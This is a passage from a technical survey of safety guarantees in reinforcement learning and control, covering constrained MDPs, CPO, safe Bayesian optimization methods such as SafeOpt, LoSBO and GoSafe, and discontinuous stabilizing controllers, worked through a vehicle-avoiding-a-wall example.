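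Because of these ties, the policy often oscillates during training instead of settling. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the usual guarantees therefore apply to a policy chosen at random from all those produced during training. This random choice mixes occupancy measures, so it can safely combine a policy that passes on the left with one that passes on the right. However, the limit holds only on average over the choice, and any single policy may violate it badly. Lu and colleagues add a reward for randomness, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the optimum and of satisfying the limits after roughly ε^(−3.5) gradient evaluations. Unlike many earlier results of this kind, theirs does not require that runs can start in every state.

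### Deterministic policies and uncertain models

Engineers often prefer a deterministic policy for a safety-critical machine. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies too, provided that no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. A vehicle that always starts exactly at the centre violates this condition. When the condition holds, the policy can use small differences between states instead of random choice. In the route example, the robot could take the short route from half of its starting positions and the long route from the rest.

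The result covers all deterministic policies, including discontinuous ones. But to prove that their training method converges, Rozada and colleagues also assume that the value of an action, after a quadratic correction, is a concave function of the action. At distance 1 from the wall and y = 0, only full left and full right avoid a crash, so the value peaks at those two actions and is lower between them. The correction can make the function concave only if it outweighs the penalty for a crash.

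Model uncertainty also complicates randomization. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires the limits to hold for every transition model in a given set, and gives a two-state example with a nonzero duality gap. The policy recovered from a mixed occupancy measure depends on the model, so a single memoryless policy may not reproduce the mix under every model. Drawing one of two policies at the start and keeping it avoids this problem, because the worst-case cost is at most the average of the two policies' worst-case costs. The two-state example is therefore evidence against memoryless policies, not against mixing in general.

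### Approximating a jump with a network

A network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if, for every policy, some choice of weights brings the network's action probabilities within ε of the policy's at every state. They measure this distance as the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. Their second theorem bounds the resulting loss in the dual value by a constant times ε/(1 − γ).

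This assumption fails when the target policy jumps. Suppose the policy steers left for y > 0 and right for y < 0. These action distributions do not overlap, so their distance is 2. If the network's distribution varies continuously with the state, then at y = 0 it must be within ε of both, so ε must be at least 1. For nonnegative rewards, the theorem's lower bound on the dual value is then zero or less and gives no information.

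However, the proof uses a weaker condition than the definition. Paternain and colleagues bound the error in the occupancy measure using only the average distance over the states that the target policy visits. A steep network differs from the jump only in a narrow strip, so this average can be small if the initial states are spread out. The bound on expected return and cost then still holds, even though the distance at the jump itself is at least 1.

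Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks are generally not universal in their sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) still assumes universality. In Paternain and colleagues' experiment, an agent had to avoid the shorter of two bridges with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap grew when they forced larger groups of neighbouring cells to share a policy, and with the largest groups the agent failed to learn the task.

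### Constrained policy optimization

The guarantees so far concern the result of training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the cost after every update. Their algorithm, CPO, estimates the return and cost of nearby policies from data collected with the current policy π_k. It then picks the policy with the best estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy must also lie in a trust region, meaning that its average KL divergence from π_k over the visited states is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that

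J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost at any state if the system follows the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards.

The proof holds for any class of policies, continuous or not, so a forced jump does not invalidate it. But the bound can be very loose. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400ε_C. If the total cost of a run is at most 1, the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.0007. Close to the wall, a single step can determine whether the vehicle crashes, so ε_C can be close to 1 even if the update affects very few states.

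The trust region does not protect individual states either. Suppose the policy draws its steering from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.5. Reversing the mean from full left (−1) to full right (1) gives a KL divergence of 8 at that state. If the trust region limits the average KL divergence to δ = 0.01, an update can make this reversal at one in 800 visited states.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. The worst case is over the policies that an update might produce, not over starting states. Achiam and colleagues approximate the update for large networks, so the bound does not strictly apply to the policies in their experiments.

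### From an average to every start

In the wall example, suppose the starting positions are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, again at distance 1.5. The steep controller with the narrowest possible crash band crashes with probability exp(−1 − L/2)/L. This probability falls below 1 per cent at about L = 4.3, so a continuous controller can satisfy a 1 per cent limit on crash probability, but no finite L satisfies a limit of zero.

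This probability depends on where the vehicle starts. For L = 5, it is 0.6 per cent with uniform starts. If the vehicle follows a lane marking and always starts within 0.01 of the centre, the same controller crashes in 60 per cent of runs. It always crashes from the exact centre. A bound on expected cost that held in training can therefore fail in use even if the controller and the plant stay the same.

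*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) strengthens the constraint by requiring the expected future cost to stay within a state-dependent limit after every history that can occur. This prevents safe runs from compensating for dangerous ones. If the starts form a fine grid that includes a point in the crash band, a continuous controller violates any limit below 1 at that point, however rarely that start occurs.

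The stronger requirement also changes which policies are best. In Gan and Mandal's example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where a risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states. A memoryless policy must never take the risky action, because it acts the same way in state 3 wherever the run began. A policy with memory can take the action in runs that began in state 2, and it earns γ/2 on average over all runs.

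Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the actions of a nearly optimal policy with memory. That policy keeps one target for future reward and one for future cost and updates both after each step, so it does not need to store its whole history.

Other work limits the cost of each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) adds up the amounts by which steps exceed their limits, so steps below the limit cannot offset steps above it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* blocks actions whose immediate cost exceeds a threshold based on the remaining budget and time. Neither helps the vehicle avoid the wall if only the collision has a cost, because every earlier step has zero cost. The cost would have to depend on whether the vehicle can still avoid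 the wall.

### Drawing the direction at random

A randomized policy can avoid the jump in its action probabilities by steering left with probability one half in every state. Whether the vehicle clears the wall then depends on how often the policy draws a direction. From the centre at distance 1.5, a vehicle that draws left or right once and keeps to that direction always clears the wall.

Suppose it instead draws again every 0.1 time units, with equal odds. It makes 15 draws, each of which moves it 0.1 to the left or right. To end at least 1 unit from the centre, it needs at least 13 draws in the same direction. The probability of this is

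2 × (105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.7 per cent,

where 105, 15 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 13, 14 and 15 draws to the left. The vehicle crashes in the other 99.3 per cent of runs.

| Time between draws | Number of draws | Probability of clearing the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 150 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

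With time Δ between draws, the final position has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1.5Δ), so frequent draws nearly cancel out and the vehicle drives almost straight ahead. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) proves a general version of this result. As the interval between draws shrinks, the system's behaviour converges to that of a system whose velocity at each state is the average over the policy's actions. If the actions do not affect the system's noise and suitable Lipschitz conditions hold, individual trajectories also converge, with an error of order √Δ.

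Letting the odds vary with position does not solve the problem if they vary gradually. Let p(y) be the probability of steering left at position y. In the limit of frequent draws, the vehicle follows the deterministic controller with lateral speed 2p(y) − 1. If p has Lipschitz constant 2.5, this controller has Lipschitz constant L = 5, and its crash band is at least 0.012 wide. The coin-toss policy recovered from the mixed occupancy measure clears the wall however short the interval between draws is, but its probability of steering left jumps from 0 to 1 at the centre.

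## Safe exploration with assumed smoothness and connected safe sets

A limit on average cost still allows some runs to crash, which is a problem when tuning a controller on a laboratory's only robot. Safe exploration methods try to make every experiment safe, usually with high probability. They start from a controller that already works and decide which untested controllers are also safe by assuming that the outcome of an experiment varies smoothly with the controller's settings. Engineers can't fully check this assumption without running the experiments it is supposed to make safe.

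### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe region

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in 2015. It tunes a few parameters of a controller, such as gains. Let θ be a setting of these parameters and m(θ) the safety margin in an experiment with this setting. The setting is safe if m(θ) ≥ 0. The function m is unknown, and each experiment gives one noisy measurement of m(θ). The engineer supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant M for m.

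SafeOpt models m as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the values of m at any settings have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values of m at two settings, which is usually large when the settings are close. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

1. From the measurements so far, compute a predicted margin μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) for every setting.
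2. Take μ(θ) − βσ(θ) as a lower bound on the margin, where β is a scaling factor.
3. Add a setting θ′ to the safe region if, for some θ already in the region, the lower bound at θ is at least M|θ − θ′|.
4. Consider the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the region, and test the one with the widest confidence interval.

The one-weight controller from the wall example moves the vehicle sideways at a constant speed θ. The vehicle clears the edge of the wall by m(θ) = 1.5|θ| − 1, so M = 1.5. At θ = 1 the margin is 0.5. If SafeOpt's lower bound there is 0.3, it certifies every setting within 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 of θ = 1, down to θ = 0.8. With more measurements, the lower bound approaches 0.5 and the certified region extends toward θ = 2/3, where the vehicle just touches the edge.

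Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a controller on a real quadrotor with a modified version of SafeOpt and had no failures. They left out the Lipschitz constant because they regarded it as one more parameter to tune. Instead, they accepted as safe every setting whose lower confidence bound on performance was above the safety threshold. They set the scaling factor for the confidence intervals to β = 2.

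### Where the RKHS norm enters

The safety proof needs a lower bound that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all settings and after every experiment. In Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the scaling factor that achieves this is, for an assumed noise variance λ below 1,

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R bounds the size of the noise, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings. B must be at least the norm of m in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel.

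The RKHS norm measures how large and how rough a function is. If m is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, m(θ) = Σ αᵢk(θ, cᵢ), its squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ). A single bump of height 1 has norm 1 under the common squared exponential kernel, k(θ, θ′) = exp(−|θ − θ′|²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. For this kernel, the norm also limits the slope:

|m(θ) − m(θ′)| ≤ ‖m‖ |θ − θ′|/ℓ.

A margin that changes by 2 over a tenth of a length scale therefore has a norm of at least 20. Functions with a finite norm under this kernel have derivatives of every order, so a margin with a jump has no finite norm. Neither does one with a kink, such as 1.5|θ| − 1 on an interval around zero.

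In practice B makes up most of β. In the main comparison by Fiedler and colleagues, the norm is 10, the noise is at most 0.01, λ and δ are both 0.01, and each run has 20 iterations. The formula gives a β between 10.3 and 11. Published implementations had used constants such as 2, 3 or 4, because valid bounds were often too cautious for exploration or hard to compute.

### What a wrong bound does

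Fiedler and colleagues tested these shortcuts on smooth random functions with norm 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so that both safe and unsafe settings existed, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. They then ran it 10,000 times on one function, with fresh noise and a random safe start each time. SafeOpt tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2 and in none with the valid β. When they computed β from a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the nominal limit was 1 per cent.

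These counts come from the least favourable of 100 functions. The table shows the results for all of them, with 10,000 runs per function. Final performance is how far the recommended setting lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
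| SafeOpt, norm assumed 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate is just below the nominal 1 per cent. But the guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately, and an engineer usually has only one plant. Overestimating the norm is safe, but doubling the correct value stopped two thirds of the runs before they began. None of these functions contains a jump, so every violation comes from a wrong constant in an otherwise suitable model.

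Engineers have no reliable way to find the right constant. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Data alone give only a lower bound, because the smoothest function through the measurements never has a larger norm than the true function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) extrapolates this lower bound as the measured points get denser. The method needs noise-free measurements, extra smoothness and safe access to the whole function, so it suits approximating an existing controller but not experimenting on an unknown plant. Recent guarantees still assume the constant is given. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known norm bound on the error of its plant model, and *Safe Bayesian optimization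 across noise models via scenario programming* assumes that the norms are known.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. It needs a Lipschitz constant M and a bound E on the measurement noise. If a test at θ gives the measurement y, LoSBO certifies every θ′ with

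y − E − M|θ − θ′| ≥ 0.

This holds because the true margin at θ is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most M|θ − θ′| between θ and θ′. In the constant-speed example with E = 0.1, a measurement of 0.55 at θ = 1 certifies all settings down to 1 − 0.45/1.5 = 0.7.

This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, if M and E are correct. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to test next, so a poor β can slow the search but not make it unsafe. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that exploration eventually covers the reachable region. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches the balls around tested settings directly, because the grids that SafeOpt uses become impractical above about three parameters.

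The argument also works if the margin falls by at most φ(|θ − θ′|) for some known, continuous and increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. This weaker assumption allows a margin like √θ, which has no Lipschitz constant near zero, but still rules out jumps.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also calls finding a Lipschitz bound "not trivial". The best reply is that a Lipschitz constant at least has a physical meaning. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation,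 and leave practitioners to judge each case. In the experiments above, though, the constant came from the test function, which is not available for a real plant. Estimating the constant from experiments is circular, because those experiments must already be safe.

### Estimating the norm while exploring

Tokmak and colleagues keep the RKHS norm but estimate it again after every experiment.

1. Generate 1,000 random functions from the kernel that agree with the measurements up to noise.
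2. Compute their norms, which is easy because the formula for each function is known.
3. Discard some of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as B. At the paper's settings, the theorem permits discarding nearly 80.

A recurrent neural network provides a separate estimate that serves as a lower limit on B. The method also computes norms on small cubes around the tested settings. A single norm for the whole space can be needlessly large because a margin is often roughest in unsafe regions that the search never enters.

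At the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that all experiments are safe with probability at least 89 per cent. This is weak for a robot that must never crash, but in a test on 200 functions the estimate was too low only twice. Tokmak and colleagues also adjusted trained policies, with up to eight parameters, in six simulated tasks, and their method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six. SafeOpt often violated the safety constraint when the assumed norm was small, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the norm was large. On a real pendulum, 30 iterations of their method improved the balancing controller without an unsafe experiment.

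The theorem assumes that the true norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the unknown function. Their earlier method, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed that the average random norm is at least as large as the true one. Neither version helps if the unknown function has a jump, because every random function is continuous and has a finite norm.

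*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a different kind of uncertainty bound in a SafeOpt-like algorithm and proves that each iteration is safe. The guarantee still requires a safe starting set and valid lower bounds.

### How quickly outcomes change with the settings

The plant itself may be smooth and still produce a very large M. Let the closed-loop system be x′ = F(x, θ), where F has Lipschitz constant L in the state and P in the setting. Start two runs from the same state with different settings. The gap between them grows at a rate of at most L times the gap plus P|θ − θ′|, so at time T it is at most

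(P/L)(exp(LT) − 1)|θ − θ′|.

The system x′ = Lx + θ reaches this bound when it starts at zero. For L = P = 1, the final state changes by 1.7 times the change in θ at T = 1, 147 times at T = 5 and 22,000 times at T = 10. Well-damped systems are much less sensitive to θ. For x′ = −x + θ, the final state never changes by more than θ does, however long the run.

Tokmak and colleagues give a discrete example, x_{k+1} = ax_k, which settles at zero for a = 0.9999 and diverges for a = 1.0001. Starting from 1, the two systems are still close after 1,000 steps, at 0.90 and 1.11, so a short experiment may not reveal the difference. After 100,000 steps they are at about 0.00005 and 22,000.

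Suppose the vehicle at the wall has a controller that sets its lateral speed to 5(y − θ), limited to between −1 and 1. The controller changes from steering right to steering left at y = θ. The vehicle again starts at y = 0 and distance 1.5. At θ = 0 it drives straight into the middle of the wall, and it crashes whenever |θ| is below about 0.0062. The margin's steepest slope with respect to θ is exp(7.5) − 1, or about 1,807.

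With this correct value, LoSBO is safe but slow. The margin is at most 0.5, so even a noise-free test certifies settings only up to 0.5/1,807 = 0.00028 away, and covering one unit of θ takes more than 3,600 tests. Suppose instead that an engineer has tested only settings up to θ = −0.05 and assumes M = 3, the steepest slope in that range. The margin at −0.05 is 0.37, so LoSBO certifies everything up to about 0.07, including all the settings that crash.

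If the controller switches discontinuously, no value of M is large enough. Suppose it steers fully left if y ≥ θ and fully right otherwise, and the vehicle starts at y = 0.7. The vehicle passes on the left with a margin of 1.2 for every θ up to 0.7, but for any higher θ it turns right, reaches y = −0.8 and hits the wall. The measurements below 0.7 are all equal, so the function looks smooth. With M = 2, a test at θ = 0.65 certifies settings up to 1.25. A larger M only makes the steps smaller, and after enough tests the certified region still extends past 0.7.

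This guarantee is false, not just cautious or empty. The method predicts the result of an untried experiment by assuming that the outcome varies smoothly with the setting, but here the outcome jumps. A task that forces a controller to switch does not always cause such a jump. If the same vehicle starts at the centre, moving the switching line past it changes the side on which the vehicle passes but leaves the margin at 0.5.

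### Lipschitz policies and Lipschitz plants

Safe exploration can also enlarge a region of states instead of a region of settings. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as staying inside the basin of attraction of a goal. The method starts with a Lyapunov function v and a policy that works near the goal.

1. Model the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, which gives an upper bound on the value of v after one step.
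2. Search for the policy with the largest level c such that this bound is lower than v at every grid state with v ≤ c. The difference must exceed L_v(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)τ, where τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid and L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the plant and the policy.
3. Collect data inside this region, at uncertain state-action pairs whose next state is still sure to be inside it, and repeat.

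The required difference accounts for the states between grid points, as in the grid checks used for verification. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the method certifies lies inside the policy's true basin. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to train a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

Although L_π and L_f look alike in the formula, only the assumption about L_f can be wrong. The designer imposes L_π as a limit, and the search considers only policies that respect it. L_f is an assumption about the plant. If a robot's foot strikes the ground and its velocity changes abruptly between two grid states, no finite L_f is correct, and the certified region may contain states from which the robot falls. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such plants because even a slight change of policy can drastically change their behaviour.

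A task that requires the policy to jump therefore makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe. Suppose the goal is at the origin, v is the squared distance from it, and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). No state inside the obstacle can belong to the basin, so the certified region can't grow beyond the disc of radius 2. It leaves out the free state (−2.5, 0), although a robot could drive straight to the goal from there. Another Lyapunov function might give a region that includes that state, but by the basin argument none gives a region that surrounds the obstacle.

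### Safe settings in separate regions

In the constant-speed example, the safe settings form two separate intervals, one for each side of the wall. SafeOpt explores only the interval where it starts. If M is correct, every setting within a step of a tested one is safe, so SafeOpt can never step across a gap of unsafe settings, however narrow.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that exploration on a finite set of settings reaches, up to a tolerance ε, every setting that can be certified safe step by step from the starting set. Even exact values of the function at every certified setting would not extend this region. SafeOpt is therefore guaranteed to find the best setting only within the reachable region.

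Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *BOATS*, a paper on gas turbines, where sound waves and the flame can amplify each other until the pulsations damage the machine. Before their combustor experiments, they ran SafeOpt on an artificial problem with one parameter p, whose safe settings formed two intervals, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the first interval and found the best setting there, near p = 7.5, without testing an unsafe one. It never reached the best setting overall, p = 14. By the paper's formula, the quantity to be minimized is about 101 at the setting SafeOpt found and −155 at p = 14.

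Missing a second safe region can reduce performance, but it can't make a certified setting unsafe, because SafeOpt's safety proof doesn't use connectedness. Safety suffers only indirectly, for example if wear makes every setting in the first region unsafe and the engineer has no tested alternative.

### GoSafe and its backup controller

SafeOpt assumes that nobody can stop an experiment once it starts. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) drops this restriction. If a sensor tracks the robot's state during a test, a backup controller can take over before anything breaks, so the algorithm can try settings that it has not certified as safe.

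1. Run ordinary SafeOpt from the normal starting state until the region stops growing.
2. Explore combinations of settings and starting states, to learn from which states a known setting can keep the robot safe.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the parameter space. If the state reaches the border of the learned safe set, switch to a setting that is safe from there.

If GoSafe completes a test in the third stage without intervening, it adds the new setting to the safe set and explores around it with the first two stages, which lets it cross a gap between safe regions. In the wall example, a vehicle that drives straight from the centre can try an unknown setting for up to 0.5 units of time before it is too late for any backup to prevent a collision, because full steering to either side clears the wall only from a distance of 1 or more.

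GoSafe's safety theorem assumes a Lipschitz plant, safety functions with a known bound on their RKHS norm, a safe starting setting and continuous monitoring of the state. GoSafe doesn't need a connected safe region, but it keeps the smoothness assumptions that can make SafeOpt's guarantee false if they don't hold. To find the best setting overall, GoSafe also needs that setting's trajectory to stay away from the border of the safe set GoSafe can learn. Otherwise the backup interrupts every test of the setting, and GoSafe never accepts it.

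Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm must keep upright. They tuned two gains, running 20 iterations of the first stage and 100 of the second. In the third stage, the backup controller had to end most experiments early. GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller earned a slightly higher reward than the best one in the first region. The pole never dropped in several complete runs. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller in only 28 and 18 iterations, but it failed 10 and 7 times, respectively.

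The hardware test did not meet all the conditions of the theorem. The sensors sampled the state 50 times a second instead of continuously, so the backup took over some distance before the border. The scaling factor was the constant 3 instead of the value derived from the RKHS norm in the theorem.

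## Running a discontinuous controller, with and without sensor noise

When every safe controller is discontinuous, the usual existence theorems for differential equations do not show that the closed-loop system x' = f(x, π(x)) has any trajectories, because they require a continuous right-hand side. The discontinuity also makes the controller sensitive to sensor noise, because a tiny measurement error near the switching line can reverse its action.

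### Three kinds of solution

Sontag gives an example of an equation without a solution. Let x' = u, where the controller applies u = −1 for x ≥ 0 and u = +1 for x < 0. A state that starts at 0.5 reaches zero after 0.5 units of time and then can't continue. It can't stay at zero because the velocity there is −1, and it can't move to either side because the velocity on each side points back towards zero.

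There are several ways to define a solution when the controller jumps.

- A Carathéodory solution is an (absolutely) continuous path whose velocity equals f(x, π(x)) at almost every time.
- A Filippov solution can also move, at a jump, with any weighted average of the limiting velocities around it.
- A sample-and-hold solution describes a digital controller, which measures the state at discrete times and keeps the action fixed in between. Between two measurements the action is constant, so the ordinary theorems apply.

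The table compares them on Sontag's example and on the vehicle at the wall. The vehicle steers fully left (+1) if its lateral position y is at least 0 and fully right (−1) otherwise. Both systems start at zero, and τ is the time between measurements.

| Kind of solution | Sontag's example: both sides push towards 0 | Vehicle at the wall: both sides push away from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Carathéodory | None | Moves left or moves right |
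| Filippov | Stays at 0 | Moves left, moves right, or stays at 0 for any length of time |
| Sample-and-hold | Goes back and forth between 0 and −τ | Moves left |

The Filippov solution that stays at 0 drives the vehicle straight into the wall. Zhao and colleagues' proof for Filippov solutions relies on the set of safe actions being convex, which it isn't at the wall, so whether the controller counts as safe depends on which kind of solution is used.

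### Filippov solutions and Brockett's condition

Brockett's condition requires that the plant can produce every sufficiently small velocity. *Asymptotic Behaviour of Feedback Controlled Systems and the Ubiquity of the Brockett-Krasnosel’skĭı-Zabrĕıko Property* (Ryan, 2002) restates a 1994 theorem that extends this condition to discontinuous controllers of Filippov's kind, which assign a closed, bounded and convex set of actions to every state. At a jump, this set contains the actions on both sides and everything between them. The theorem applies only to plants that turn convex sets of actions into convex sets of velocities, as every control-affine plant does.

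The proof approximates the set-valued closed-loop velocity by a Lipschitz function. Because the sets are convex, the function's graph can be made arbitrarily close to the velocity's graph. Stability implies that this function has a nonzero topological degree, which is a signed count of its zeros, and the set-valued velocity has the same degree. The velocity therefore takes every sufficiently small value, as in the continuous case.

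Ryan also shows that if such a controller makes every trajectory converge to a closed and bounded set, not necessarily a point, the plant must satisfy Brockett's condition. A continuous controller can stabilize a circle for the nonholonomic integrator, but this plant doesn't satisfy the condition, so no controller of the kind Ryan considers can bring every starting state to that circle. Sontag notes a stronger result for control-affine plants. If a discontinuous controller stabilizes the target in Filippov's sense, a continuous one can too.

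Under other kinds of solution, a discontinuous controller can stabilize some plants that no continuous controller stabilizes. One such plant has velocity uz² and moves along circles through the origin, which is the target. Substituting w = 1/z gives w' = −u, so the real part of w changes at the rate −u, its imaginary part is constant, and the target lies at infinity. The controller applies u = −1 if the real part is at least 0 and u = +1 otherwise, so the real part moves away from zero, as the vehicle's lateral position does. Every Carathéodory and every sample-and-hold solution converges to the target, but one Filippov solution stays forever at the point of its circle farthest from the target.

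A controller can also avoid Brockett's obstruction without jumping if its action depends continuously on both the state and a clock. Sontag credits Coron with a general result of this kind for controllable driftless plants. But a clock doesn't help a robot reach its goal from all around an obstacle, because a loop of starting points around the obstacle still can't shrink to the goal without crossing the obstacle.

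### A stabilizing controller for every controllable plant

A plant is asymptotically controllable if, for every starting state, some sequence of actions brings it to the target. If the plant starts near the target, it must also be able to stay near it on the way, using bounded actions. The definition allows a different sequence for each starting state and doesn't require a single rule that maps states to actions.

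Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, proved that such a rule nevertheless exists. If the plant is locally Lipschitz and asymptotically controllable, some controller, possibly discontinuous, stabilizes the target in the sample-and-hold sense. Malisoff, Krichman and Sontag (2004), in *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds*, spell out what this means. Choose a radius R for the starting states and a smaller radius r around the target. There are then a sampling interval δ, a time T and a distance M such that, if the controller always measures again within δ, every trajectory that starts within R of the target

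- stays within M of the target at all times;
- stays within r of the target after time T.

M depends only on R and goes to zero as R does. The same controller works for every R and r, but a smaller r may require a smaller δ. At a fixed sampling rate, the theorem therefore guarantees only practical convergence, meaning the state enters and stays in a small ball around the target. In Sontag's example, the state eventually moves back and forth within τ of zero. At a speed of 1 metre per second, keeping the state within 1 millimetre of zero takes 1,000 measurements per second.

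Malisoff and colleagues extend the theorem from Euclidean space to smooth manifolds, such as the set of a satellite's orientations. They embed the manifold in a larger Euclidean space and extend the plant so that a state on the manifold can't leave it. The free space around a closed obstacle is also a manifold, so the theorem applies to a point robot that can move with any velocity. It gives a single sampled controller that brings the robot to the goal from every free position without a collision, which no continuous controller can do. The controller may need to sample faster when the robot starts close to the obstacle.

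### Building the controller from a Lyapunov function with ridges

The construction uses a control Lyapunov function V, meaning that at every state except the target, some action lowers V. Sontag proved that every asymptotically controllable plant has a continuous V, essentially the smallest total penalty incurred in reaching the target. But V may have kinks, where it has no gradient.

At a kink, where V has no gradient, proximal subgradients are used instead. These are the slopes, at the point of contact, of parabolas that touch the graph of V from below. At zero, the proximal subgradients of |x| are all the slopes from −1 to 1, while −|x| has none because no parabola can touch its peak from below. V may have ridges, since the requirement that some action lowers V applies only where a proximal subgradient exists.

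For the plant with velocity uz², one such function is V = r²/(r + |x|), where r is the distance from the origin. V has a ridge along the y-axis. Everywhere else, one of the actions −1 and +1 lowers V at a rate of at least r²/2. On the ridge, the controller may use either action.

For a general plant, the construction runs roughly as follows.

1. Replace V by V_α(x), the minimum over all y of V(y) + |x − y|²/(2α²). For small α this function is close to V, and it is locally Lipschitz.
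2. At the measured state x, find a y that attains the minimum and let ζ = (x − y)/α². This vector is a proximal subgradient of V at y, so some action lowers V there. For small α, y is close to x, and the same action gives ζ·f(x, u) ≤ −m for some m > 0.
3. Apply the action that makes ζ·f(x, u) smallest, and hold it until the next measurement.

To see why this works, keep the same y when the state moves by a displacement h. The definition of V_α then gives

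V_α(x + h) ≤ V_α(x) + ζ·h + |h|²/(2α²).

Over an interval τ, the displacement is about τf(x, u), so V_α falls by at least mτ minus a constant times τ². If τ is small enough, V_α falls at every step, even if the state crosses a ridge. Both m and α differ between shells around the target, and so does the required sampling rate.

Rifford (2002) uses a semiconcave V, which may have ridges but no downward-pointing kinks. Semiconcavity gives an explicit formula for the controller, which extends Sontag's formula for control-affine plants to discontinuous controllers.

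### How small errors lead to a crash

Without measurement errors, the switching rule keeps the vehicle safe from every starting point at distance 1.5 from the wall. Now suppose the sensor measures y with an error of up to ε, and the vehicle starts at the centre.

1. The error is −ε at first, so the reading is negative and the vehicle steers right.
2. When the vehicle reaches y = −ε/2, the error changes to +ε. The reading is now positive, and the vehicle steers left.
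3. At y = ε/2, the error changes back to −ε, and so on.

The vehicle zigzags within ε/2 of the centre line until it hits the middle of the wall. If ε = 0.001, the error changes about 1,500 times on the way. A smaller ε only makes the changes more frequent.

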